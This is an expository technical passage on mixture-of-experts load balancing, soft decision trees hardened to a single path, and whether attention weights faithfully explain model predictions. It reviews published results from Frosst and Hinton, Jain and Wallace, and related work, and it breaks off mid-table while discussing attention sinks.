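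### Load balancing

Without correction, mixture-of-experts routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) describes how experts that receive slightly more tokens early on get more updates, become better suited to those tokens, and attract still more, while the rest remain undertrained. Uneven use also slows computation, since different experts usually run on different chips and the others have to wait for the busiest one.

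Frosst and Hinton found a similar problem in trees, where some gates got stuck sending almost all inputs to one side, with gradients close to zero. They added a penalty that pushed each gate toward an even split on average, and halved its strength at each deeper level because an uneven split may be appropriate near the leaves.

The usual remedy in language models is an extra loss

L_balance = αN(f₁P₁ + … + f_NP_N)

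where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of all selections, Pᵢ is its average probability under the router, and α sets the strength. With four experts used evenly, the sum times N is 1. If one expert has 70% of both quantities and the others have 10% each, it is 2.08.

Hou and Yurtsever derive the balancing gradient, which lowers the scores of overloaded experts in proportion to their excess load and raises the scores of underused ones. The language-modeling gradient may oppose these changes, and routing settles where the two gradients cancel. Because the balancing gradient contains no information about what any expert computes, part of an expert's weight may come from the need to keep all the experts in use rather than from its usefulness for the token.

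A second method, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overloaded ones. The gate weights still come from the original scores, so the biases don't distort them, but the biases can exclude the expert with the highest original score. Suppose three experts have scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22, and biases of −0.08, 0 and +0.02. The adjusted scores are 0.22, 0.24 and 0.24, so a layer that runs two experts leaves out the first. The top-weighted expert therefore has the highest original score only among the selected experts.

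### Why balancing can work against specialization by subject

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that balancing makes a router ignore whatever all its tokens share. They write each token's hidden state as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the shared part and the individual parts ξᵢ are independent and average to zero. The router multiplies this vector by a matrix R to get the scores.

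When scores are small, a softmax over N experts is approximately linear, and each expert's weight is about 1/N plus 1/N times the amount by which its score exceeds the experts' average. Averaging over all tokens removes the part of the scores specific to each token, so any remaining imbalance comes from Rμ. Perfect balance then requires Rμ to add the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the softmax nor the selection.

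The proof assumes small scores, a simplified squared version of the balancing loss, and a router trained for balance alone. Since real routers also learn from the language-modeling loss, Wang and colleagues expect them to suppress the shared direction only partly. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. The comparison is at best suggestive, because the two models also used different optimizers. In addition, hidden states became more alike in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b but not in those of Trinity-Mini, so Trinity-Mini's router had less to suppress. DeepSeek V2 Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture, showed the same contrast but also differed in optimizer.

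The shared part depends on which tokens the loss averages over. In varied text, it contains little about any one subject, so the router can ignore it without harming specialization. If every token comes from computer code, the shared part includes the fact that the text is code, and the router learns not to use that information.

Lasy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a counting argument. They assume that a text is mostly about one subject and that a training batch is small enough to contain few subjects. If the balancing loss spreads the batch evenly over all the experts, it must send tokens from the same subject to different experts. Over many batches, each expert therefore receives tokens from many subjects. The argument doesn't require small scores or a linear router.

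*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on that assumption. Training splits a large batch into micro-batches of a few texts each, often all from one domain, and many training programs compute the balancing loss within each micro-batch. Qiu and colleagues compared this with computing the loss from selection counts over the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or math. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on math, and selection frequencies differed clearly between domains.

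Whole-batch balancing also improved the models. In one with 64 experts per layer, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) fell from 8.167 to 8.038. To test whether the gain came from counting more tokens or more varied ones, Qiu and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, so nearly all of the gain came from variety. This test measured performance rather than specialization, but it supports the idea that balancing within a narrow sample causes the damage.

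Changing the balancing method does not fully solve the problem, because the number of texts used for balancing also matters. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says bias-based balancing gives experts the most freedom to specialize because it stays out of the training gradient. But in Qiu and colleagues' tests, a model balanced this way had a perplexity of 8.521 when expert selections were counted over four texts and 8.080 when they were counted over 512. The difference was smaller with the balancing loss. *EMO* (2026) describes a model designed to keep each document's tokens within a limited pool of experts. This conflicted with balancing over a few documents, but the conflict largely disappeared when the balancing loss covered many.

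It is therefore unclear how far Lasy and colleagues' argument applies to the two models they studied. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, or about 1,000 texts of 4,000 tokens each, so the argument applies to it only if OLMoE's balancing loss was calculated over much smaller groups. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

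## Soft decision trees read as a single path

Frosst and Hinton wanted a classifier whose decisions people could follow. Their loss trains every leaf to give the whole answer by itself, so their soft tree is a favorable case for a top-route explanation. They then changed the model to remove the remaining difference between it and the explanation.

### Filters, gates and leaves

They argue that a neural network's hidden units are hard to interpret because the effect of one unit depends on the activity of all the others in its layer. A tree instead makes a short series of decisions, each computed directly from the input.

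Each inner node i has a bias bᵢ and a filter wᵢ, which is a list of weights, one for each input value. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a filter for it has 784 weights and can itself be displayed as an image. The probability of taking the right branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. The inverse temperature β controls how decisive the gates are. If x·wᵢ + bᵢ is 0.5, the right branch gets 0.62 of the weight when β is 1 and 0.92 when β is 5.

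Each leaf stores one learned number per class, and a softmax turns these numbers into a distribution over the classes. This distribution is the same for every input, which is why Frosst and Hinton jokingly call the leaves bigots.

Some of the filters are easy to read. In an MNIST tree with four levels of gates, one of the lowest nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter checks for ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree that predicts the outcome of Connect4 games, the root separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the center.

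### Why the output is a single leaf

Frosst and Hinton found that averaging all the leaves was marginally more accurate on test data than using only the most probable one. But an explanation of the average has to include the filter at every node. A tree with eight levels of gates has 255 filters, and a single path uses eight of them.

The paper defines the model's output as the distribution at the most probable leaf, and all the accuracies it reports are for this hardened tree. It gives no figure for the average over leaves, so we know only that the choice reduced accuracy "marginally".

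The path then explains the hardened tree rather than the blend. A company that deployed the averaged version for its slightly higher accuracy but showed its users the single path would be explaining a model it wasn't running.

Even for the hardened tree, the greedy path does not always end at the most probable leaf. The explanation lists the filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each, so it can include a less likely branch. In the animal tree used earlier to illustrate the bounds, leaf C is the most probable, but its path would include "right at the root", although the left branch is more likely there. C is the most probable leaf only because the left-hand gate splits its share almost evenly, and the explanation would omit that gate because it isn't on C's path.

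This can't happen when the top leaf's path probability is above one half. A product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors, so every gate on the path must send more than half its weight along that path. The greedy path therefore ends at the most probable leaf, and the filters on the path are enough to determine that leaf.

### Distillation from a neural network

The lower nodes of a tree receive only a small fraction of the training data, so trees start to overfit at smaller sizes than neural networks do. To get around this, Frosst and Hinton used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They first trained a neural network, then trained the tree on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions. Such a target might include information missing from the label, such as a particular 3's slight resemblance to an 8.

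| Dataset | Levels of gates | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. The distilled tree approximates the network's outputs with an entirely different computation, so a path through it doesn't explain the network. The two models must give different answers on at least 2.45% of the MNIST test images, because their accuracies differ by that much. On Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of capital letters, the minimum is 14.9%.

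### Hardening trees that predict numbers

According to *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* (Zeng, Yao and colleagues, 2021), hardening usually works well for classification but often fails for regression, where the output is a number. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the same class scores highest, but in regression every change in the blend changes the answer.

Two soft trees can give the same output but opposite answers when each is hardened to its top-weighted leaf. Suppose a tree has leaves with values 0 and 10 and puts a weight of 0.6 on the second. Its blend is 6, and it hardens to 10. Another tree has leaves with values −10 and 30 and puts a weight of 0.4 on the second. Its blend is also 6, but it hardens to −10.

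Zeng and colleagues trained trees on small artificial tasks where they could see what went wrong. One task was a step function with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four equal intervals. A hard tree with two levels of splits can represent this function perfectly, so the task should favor hardening. They trained a soft tree of the same depth and measured its error before and after hardening throughout training. The soft tree's error mostly fell. The hardened tree's error rose at around 20,000 training steps and dropped sharply at around 30,000, so stopping training between those points would have given a better soft tree but a worse hardened one than stopping before the rise.

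The starting point also mattered a lot. The tree reached the best solution only when its gates started close to the correct boundaries. Fixing the leaves at the right values didn't help if the gates started at random. Across these runs, Zeng and colleagues again found that a better soft tree could harden into a much worse hard tree.

Their other main task was the cubic function y = 3x³, with no training data for x between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained groups of trees with five, six or seven levels on random resamples of the data, using a linear function instead of a constant at each leaf. As the trees got deeper, the soft trees agreed more closely with one another in the gap, while their hardened versions disagreed more. A researcher who judged certainty by the spread of the soft trees' predictions would therefore misjudge it for the hardened trees.

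Soft trees trained on different sets of examples from a rapidly oscillating function looked alike, but the hardened trees looked very different. These are toy problems, and Zeng and colleagues plot most of the gaps without giving numbers, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

One remedy is to make the gates steeper during training, so that the soft tree already behaves like a hard one. The table shows how β affects a gate. The slope is how fast the gate's output changes with x·w + b, and training relies on it to move the boundary.

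| β | Weight on the likelier branch when x·w + b = 1 | Slope at that point | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

When a gate is steep, inputs away from the boundary barely affect training, while inputs close to it have a large and rapidly changing effect. When Zeng and colleagues raised β to 3 and 5 on the step function, the soft and hardened trees became more alike, but the loss became harder to minimize, with sharp valleys and wide plateaus.

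Two other remedies did no better. The One-Stage Tree method made the soft and hard trees perform about equally, but both performed badly. A penalty for unbalanced splits, like the one Frosst and Hinton used, produced a good soft tree that still performed much worse once hardened.

### Measured gaps in trained trees

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) says that following a single path makes a soft tree easier to interpret but lowers its accuracy. Three kinds of tree show how large the drop can be.

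*Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) uses small neural networks as the gates of a tree, and puts others on the branches to transform the input on its way to a leaf. The paper compares the blend of all leaves with the greedy path, both in these trees and in plainer soft trees without networks on the branches.

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) built ProtoTree, a tree that distinguishes 200 bird species or 196 car types. Each node has a learned prototype, which people can view as a patch of a training image. The right branch gets a weight of e^(−d), where d is the distance between the prototype and the most similar patch of the new image in the network's internal representation. They tested the most probable leaf and the greedy path. For both, they also measured agreement, the share of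 test images on which the hardened tree predicted the same class as the blend.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with a tree that has one leaf per class. The blend's probability for a class is the path probability of that class's leaf, so the blend and the most probable leaf always predict the same class. The accuracies below for this tree come from the 2020 preprint, which compares that prediction with the greedy path's prediction.

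| Tree and task | Hard rule | Soft score | Hard score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive neural tree, MNIST | Greedy path | 99.36% | 99.31% | Not reported |
| Adaptive neural tree, CIFAR-10 | Greedy path | 91.69% | 91.68% | Not reported |
| Plainer soft tree, MNIST | Greedy path | 96.82% | 95.81% | Not reported |
| Plainer soft tree, CIFAR-10 | Greedy path | 60.71% | 59.67% | Not reported |
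| ProtoTree, birds | Top leaf | 82.20% | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| ProtoTree, birds | Greedy path | 82.20% | 82.07% | 98.7% |
| ProtoTree, cars | Top leaf | 86.58% | 86.58% | 100.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | Greedy path | 86.58% | 86.43% | 99.2% |
| Neural-backed tree, CIFAR-10 | Greedy path | 97.55% | 97.55% | Not reported |
| Neural-backed tree, CIFAR-100 | Greedy path | 82.97% | 82.21% | Not reported |
| Neural-backed tree, TinyImageNet | Greedy path | 67.72% | 64.39% | Not reported |

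Most of these gaps are tiny, but two rules can be equally accurate and still give different answers. The neural-backed tree scores 97.55% on CIFAR-10 under either rule, so the two rules could agree on every image or, if they make their errors on different images, disagree on up to 4.9% of them. ProtoTree is the only system in the table for which we know how often the explanation gives the same class as the blend.

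Nauta and colleagues also report that hardening works so well for ProtoTree because nearly every leaf either puts almost all its probability on one class or spreads it almost evenly over all of them. They prune the leaves that spread it evenly. By the earlier bound, a path probability just above one half is then almost enough to guarantee that the blend predicts the same class as the path's leaf. The greedy path does slightly worse than the top leaf, as in the two-level label trees that Joy tested, and changes the prediction for about 13 in every 1,000 bird images.

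In the adaptive neural trees, the gate probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Tanno and colleagues first grow a tree piece by piece and then train all of it together, and in many cases this joint training pushed the gates further toward 0 and 1. Their loss scores the blended prediction rather than each leaf separately, so near-certain routing can develop even when the loss doesn't require it. *ResOT* (2020) reports a similar result for trees that classify neural signals, where almost all the gates were near-certain and using a single path didn't reduce performance.

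Soft trees without networks on their branches had larger gaps. Across six versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the greedy path was worse by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points in five and, oddly, better by 1.0 point in the other. With networks on the branches, none of the six gaps exceeded 0.06 points. This suggests that decisive routing depends on having good features to split on, and that a small gap in one kind of tree is weak evidence of a small gap in another.

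Regression was again harder. On SARCOS, a robot-arm dataset, using only the greedy path raised the adaptive neural tree's squared error by 11%, from 1.384 to 1.542.

For neural-backed trees, the gap comes entirely from images where the greedy path does not end at the most probable leaf. The gap was largest, at 3.3 points, on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a smaller network, ResNet18, the gap was 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on TinyImageNet.

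*NBDT* tests, with ResNet18, whether training each node separately to pick the right child better prepares the tree for the greedy path. On CIFAR-100, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the full soft tree and the greedy path from 2.8 to 0.9 points, but it also lowered the greedy path's accuracy from 74.29% to 73.23%. The explanation became more faithful but the model became less accurate, much like with the steeper gates in the regression experiments.

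### Trees that control a system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The rule it follows is called a policy. Decision trees are attractive as policies because operators may need to check a policy before they trust it with a machine.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) train a soft tree and then convert it into an ordinary one. Besides sending each input down a single path, the conversion keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node, divides the threshold by that weight, and keeps only the most likely action at each leaf.

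Dropping features can reverse a decision that was almost certain. Suppose a steep gate tests whether 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ is greater than 1. For an input of (1, 1, 1), the sum is 1.6, and with β at 10 the gate sends 99.8% of the weight to the "yes" branch. The converted node tests only whether x₁ is greater than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so it sends the input to the "no" branch, even though the soft tree's top route was an excellent summary of the blend.

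Silva and colleagues found that their converted trees earned up to seven times the average reward of a decision tree trained on a fixed batch of data. This comparison doesn't measure what the trees lost in the conversion. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, describe the loss as severe on Pendulum, a standard task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. They found the same problem when they extracted a tree from a trained neural network. Part of the reason may be that a policy acts repeatedly, so one changed action alters every situation that follows.

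### Removing the gap by design

One solution is to train the tree for the path it will use. Amaldi, Consolo and Gandini presented such a method in *Soft classification trees* (April 2026). Their tree has soft gates but always predicts from the single leaf at the end of the greedy path. Since a sigmoid is above one half exactly when its input is positive, this tree is equivalent to an ordinary tree that tests the sign of a weighted sum at each node. They use the equivalence to prune the tree and remove features by integer programming, a method for optimizing over yes-or-no choices.

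Another solution is to avoid using a soft tree at any stage, as Marton and colleagues do for policies with a method called SYMPOL. Whenever the tree makes a prediction, SYMPOL uses only one feature per node and rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so a gate of 0.7 acts as a 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so when SYMPOL updates the tree, it calculates the gradient as if the rounding hadn't happened.

The tree is therefore an ordinary one throughout training and needs no conversion at the end. The gradient is approximated instead. Training is also less stable, because changing a split near the root can send many inputs down entirely different paths. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. The resulting trees average about 50 nodes, compared with 1,000 for VIPER, a well-known method for extracting a tree from a neural network. *Learning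 Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods and, in several environments, earned significantly higher rewards than other methods of learning tree policies.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids soft gates by repeatedly refitting an ordinary regression tree to improve a differentiable loss. The method performed about as well as VIPER. In 4 of the 17 environments tested, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks, so using a hard tree doesn't always reduce performance.

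### Splits that use fewer features

An exact path can still be unreadable if each of its filters uses hundreds of pixels. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, proposed a penalty that pushes each node to rely on a few features. It takes the absolute weights at a node, divides them by their total to get shares ρ₁, …, ρ_d, and rewards shares that are far from equal. The effective number of features at the node is

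N = 1 / (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²)

which is d if all the shares are equal and 1 if a single feature has all the weight. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.5.

| Dataset | Features | Effective number, no penalty | Effective number, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 8.94 | 1.54 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Digits | 64 | 45.28 | 9.06 | 92.3% | 94.6% |

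These are averages over five runs. The Wine test set has only about 36 examples, so the drop in accuracy there amounts to about two extra errors per run. On Digits, the penalty improved accuracy, but two standard penalties on the size of the weights improved it more, to 94.9% and 96.0%. However, they left the splits much more spread out.

The effective number for Digits averaged 9.06 but differed widely between nodes. The largest share at a node averaged 0.695, and if every node had a largest share of that size, the effective number could not be much above 2. Some nodes must therefore still depend on many pixels, and a path through one of them would be hard to read.

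Yang keeps the soft routing, so the path remains only a partial account of the output. Yang's tree also averages the leaves' raw scores before applying the softmax, whereas Frosst and Hinton turn each leaf's scores into probabilities first. Suppose the top leaf has a weight of 0.9 and scores of 1 and 0 for two classes, while the other leaf has a weight of 0.1 and scores of 0 and 20. Averaging the probabilities gives the top leaf's class a probability of 0.66. Averaging the scores gives 0.9 and 2.0, so the tree predicts the other class with a probability of 0.75. The top leaf easily meets the condition for the guarantee derived earlier for blends of probabilities, but that guarantee doesn't hold for a tree that averages scores.

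### What an exact path can still get wrong

ProtoTree avoids unreadable filters by showing an image patch at each node, but Nauta and colleagues found that patches near the root were sometimes hard to make sense of. Other patches showed the background, and one tree separated gray catbirds from black terns partly by the presence of a green leaf. It was also not always clear why the model treated an image as similar to a prototype. A reader may therefore see the exact path that the tree followed and still misunderstand what a step on it tested.

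A readable path can also make people trust a model more than its accuracy justifies. Wan and colleagues asked people to classify very blurred images with the help of two models that always disagreed. One was an ordinary network shown with a heat map of important pixels, and the other was a neural-backed tree shown with its path, such as "Animal, Mammal, Cat". Each model was right on 30% of the images, and neither was right on the other 40%. People agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167. The tree was no more accurate than the network on these images, but Wan and colleagues present the result as an improvement in trust.

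In a different survey, the path did help people find errors. People saw three images and had to identify the one that was misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's path without its final step, and in 87 of 600 when they saw heat maps and class probabilities. The improvement is large, but guessing at random would give about 200 correct responses.

Even in an ordinary decision tree with one simple test per node, the path often includes conditions that don't matter. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a condition redundant if the remaining ones guarantee the prediction. Suppose a tree answers "yes" if any of ten features is true, and tests them in order. If only the tenth is true, the path has ten conditions, but the last one guarantees the answer by itself.

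A more worrying case is a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a severe form of meningitis. One path to a positive diagnosis tests the patient's age, skin spots, stiff neck, vomiting and a variable called zone. Izza and colleagues show that if the patient is over five and the zone is 0, the tree predicts the disease whatever the symptoms are. A doctor reading the full path would see three symptoms and might reasonably assume they had affected the diagnosis.

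Such redundancy is common. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one of the longest paths were redundant. Programs that search for an optimal tree also produce redundant paths. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, two of these programs produced trees in which 75% of the paths had redundant features, and on average a third or more of the features on those paths were unnecessary.

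The redundant conditions are at least easy to remove. Izza and colleagues go through the features on a path one at a time and let each take any value. If this still allows no path with a different prediction, they drop the feature from the explanation.

Frosst and Hinton's trees probably have redundant steps as well. Eight levels of gates give 256 leaves for MNIST's ten digits, so many leaves must share a top class. If the two leaves below a node both predict 7, the direction taken at that node doesn't affect the predicted class, but the explanation still lists it. The procedure for ordinary trees can't simply remove that step, because it works by freeing one feature at a time, and every filter on the path uses the same 784 pixels.

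## Attention read as the most attended token

Hardening a soft tree makes it follow the path its users see. Attention maps usually have no such guarantee, because they show only the tokens' weights, while the model passes on a blend of all the tokens. An attention map is normally a heat map over the text, with stronger colors for larger weights.

A model's output can stay the same when its largest attention weight moves to a different word, so the most attended word is not necessarily the reason for the output. People can easily take it for the reason because the model computes the weights itself, one for each word, and they add up to one, like shares of credit. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) begins with a movie review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Jain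 and Wallace then constructed weights that favored "was" instead, and the model still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

### Different weights, same prediction

Most of the models in this debate were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. The recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer blended the hidden states, and a final layer classified the blend. Because there was only one set of attention weights, "the most attended word" at least had a clear meaning.

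Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the prediction changes with the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The ranges below cover the averages for the two classes.

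| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, model without recurrence | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Short reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

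Leave-one-out tests whether a word is necessary, so these correlations show whether words with larger weights tend to be more necessary. But they cover every word in the text, and disagreement about the order of a hundred irrelevant words can hide good agreement on the top two or three. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but reply that the same noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on nearly every dataset gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did.

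In their second experiment, they kept the hidden states fixed and used an optimizer to find attention weights as different as possible from the originals, without changing the classifier's output probabilities by more than 0.01. They measured this difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed about 0.69. For many examples, the search came close to that maximum. The main exception was notes on patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

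If the weight can move away from the top word without changing the prediction, a large weight on that word was not necessary. If nearly all the weight moves to one other word and the prediction stays the same, that other word is sufficient. But the experiment doesn't show whether the original top word was also sufficient. Testing that would require putting all the weight on it.

### Removing the most attended item

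Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested more directly whether the item with the largest weight was necessary. They set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final classifier. Their main results come from a model whose last attention layer weighs the sentences of a document, typically ten or fewer. The tasks had five or ten classes.

Removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class for about 9% of documents from Yahoo Answers, 14% from IMDb, and 10% from Amazon and Yelp. That sentence was therefore unnecessary for the decision in the large majority of cases, partly because of redundancy. For example, a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

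The weights did carry some information, since removing the most attended sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. Most of the exceptions were cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the most attended sentence's weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing them in order of attention weight should change the class quickly. Removing them in order of gradient often changed it faster. Gradient order was faster for more than half the test examples in 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the part that lets each word's vector depend on its neighbors. In all 16, gradient order was faster at least 1.6 times as often as attention order.

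Some predictions did not change until almost all the items had been removed, in order from most to least attended. The items left were the least attended, so they must have been enough to support the decision.

Models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and in them ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. The table above has a similar pattern, with much higher correlations for the model without recurrence. A recurrent encoder can spread information from the word "waste" over many hidden states, so the weight on one position is not really a weight on the word at that position.

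### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each example, without requiring that any one model could produce them all. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) similarly objects that nobody would rely on weights the model never produces.

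Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while using different weights. Its loss for each example was

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b is the original model. The first term is the total variation distance between their predictions. The second rewards a difference between their attention weights, and λ controls how large the reward is.

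They also trained models that gave every word the same weight. The table gives the F1 score of all three, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column gives the average divergence between the adversary's weights and the original ones, which again can be at most about 0.69.

| Task | Original F1 | Equal weights F1 | Adversary F1 | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
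| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

The adversaries performed about as well as the originals with substantially different attention weights, so Jain and Wallace's result partly holds under the stricter test. But the trained models' weights could vary less than those in the earlier search. On Diabetes, raising the divergence to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.690. For one IMDb review, the earlier search had put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

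The equal-weights models test whether the learned weights as a whole are necessary, not whether any single word is. On two news datasets, learned weights improved F1 by less than 0.01 over equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets, arguing that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it.

Retraining the original model from eight random starting points gave a further baseline. The attention weights hardly changed on SST, but they varied widely for patients without diabetes. It is therefore not very surprising that an adversary can also find different weights for those patients.

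Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of an adversarial model. The original weights evidently pick out words that are informative about the label, even for a different model. Of the four claims, this one is closest to nameable meaning, because it concerns what large weights have in common across many inputs.

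Wiegreffe and Pinter's more philosophical reply is that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". This reasonably defends the claim that the most attended word is sufficient for the prediction, since two words can each be enough, but none of their tests checks this by running the model on that word alone. The reply doesn't show that the word is necessary. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, and they say the adversaries should worry anyone who wants one true account of a prediction from attention.

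*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* studies how training can move attention away from words a model is not supposed to use. An auditor who checked only the attention map could then miss the model's reliance on them.

### A large weight on an almost empty vector

A token can get most of the weight and still add almost nothing to the output. Suppose an attention head blends three tokens from a review, one of which is a marker for the start of the text:

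| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.016, 0.008) | 0.02 |
| film | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.15 | (0, −4) | (0, −0.60) | 0.60 |
| Blend | | | (0.066, −0.592) | 0.60 |

A heat map would highlight the start marker, but nearly all of the output comes from "dull". The marker alone would give (0.02, 0.01), so it isn't sufficient to produce the output.

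Whether the marker is necessary depends on how we remove it. Dropping its term leaves (0.05, −0.60), which is almost the same as the blend. But if we also rescale the other two weights to sum to 1, they rise to 0.25 and 0.75, and the output becomes (0.25, −3.00), about five times as long. The marker affects the output by keeping the other weights small.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector each token contributes, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the token's weight α, where f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's final linear map. The paper applied this measure to BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

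BERT gives large weights to periods, commas and the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph, but the contributions of these tokens, measured by length, were generally small. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words, so for the separator f(x) tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. Weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation, although the length of f(x) varies for other tokens too.

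The same analysis showed that BERT gives common words shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector. Attention weights alone don't show this pattern, since their correlation with rarity was 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the top token matches human word alignments in a system that translates German into English. For each English word the system had just read, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the one with the longest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% by weight and 25.0% by contribution. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% by weight and 60.4% by contribution, so choosing the right layer reduced errors much more than using contributions instead of weights.

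Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. In the example above, if the next layer uses only the first coordinate, "dull" has no effect on it, even though its contribution is by far the longest.

### Attention sinks

Attention heads in large language models often behave like the head in that example. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention even though its meaning is not important. In Llama-2-7B, they found that nearly every head beyond the first two layers put much of its weight on the first token.

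They discovered this while trying to run models on very long texts. A model can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, and they tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
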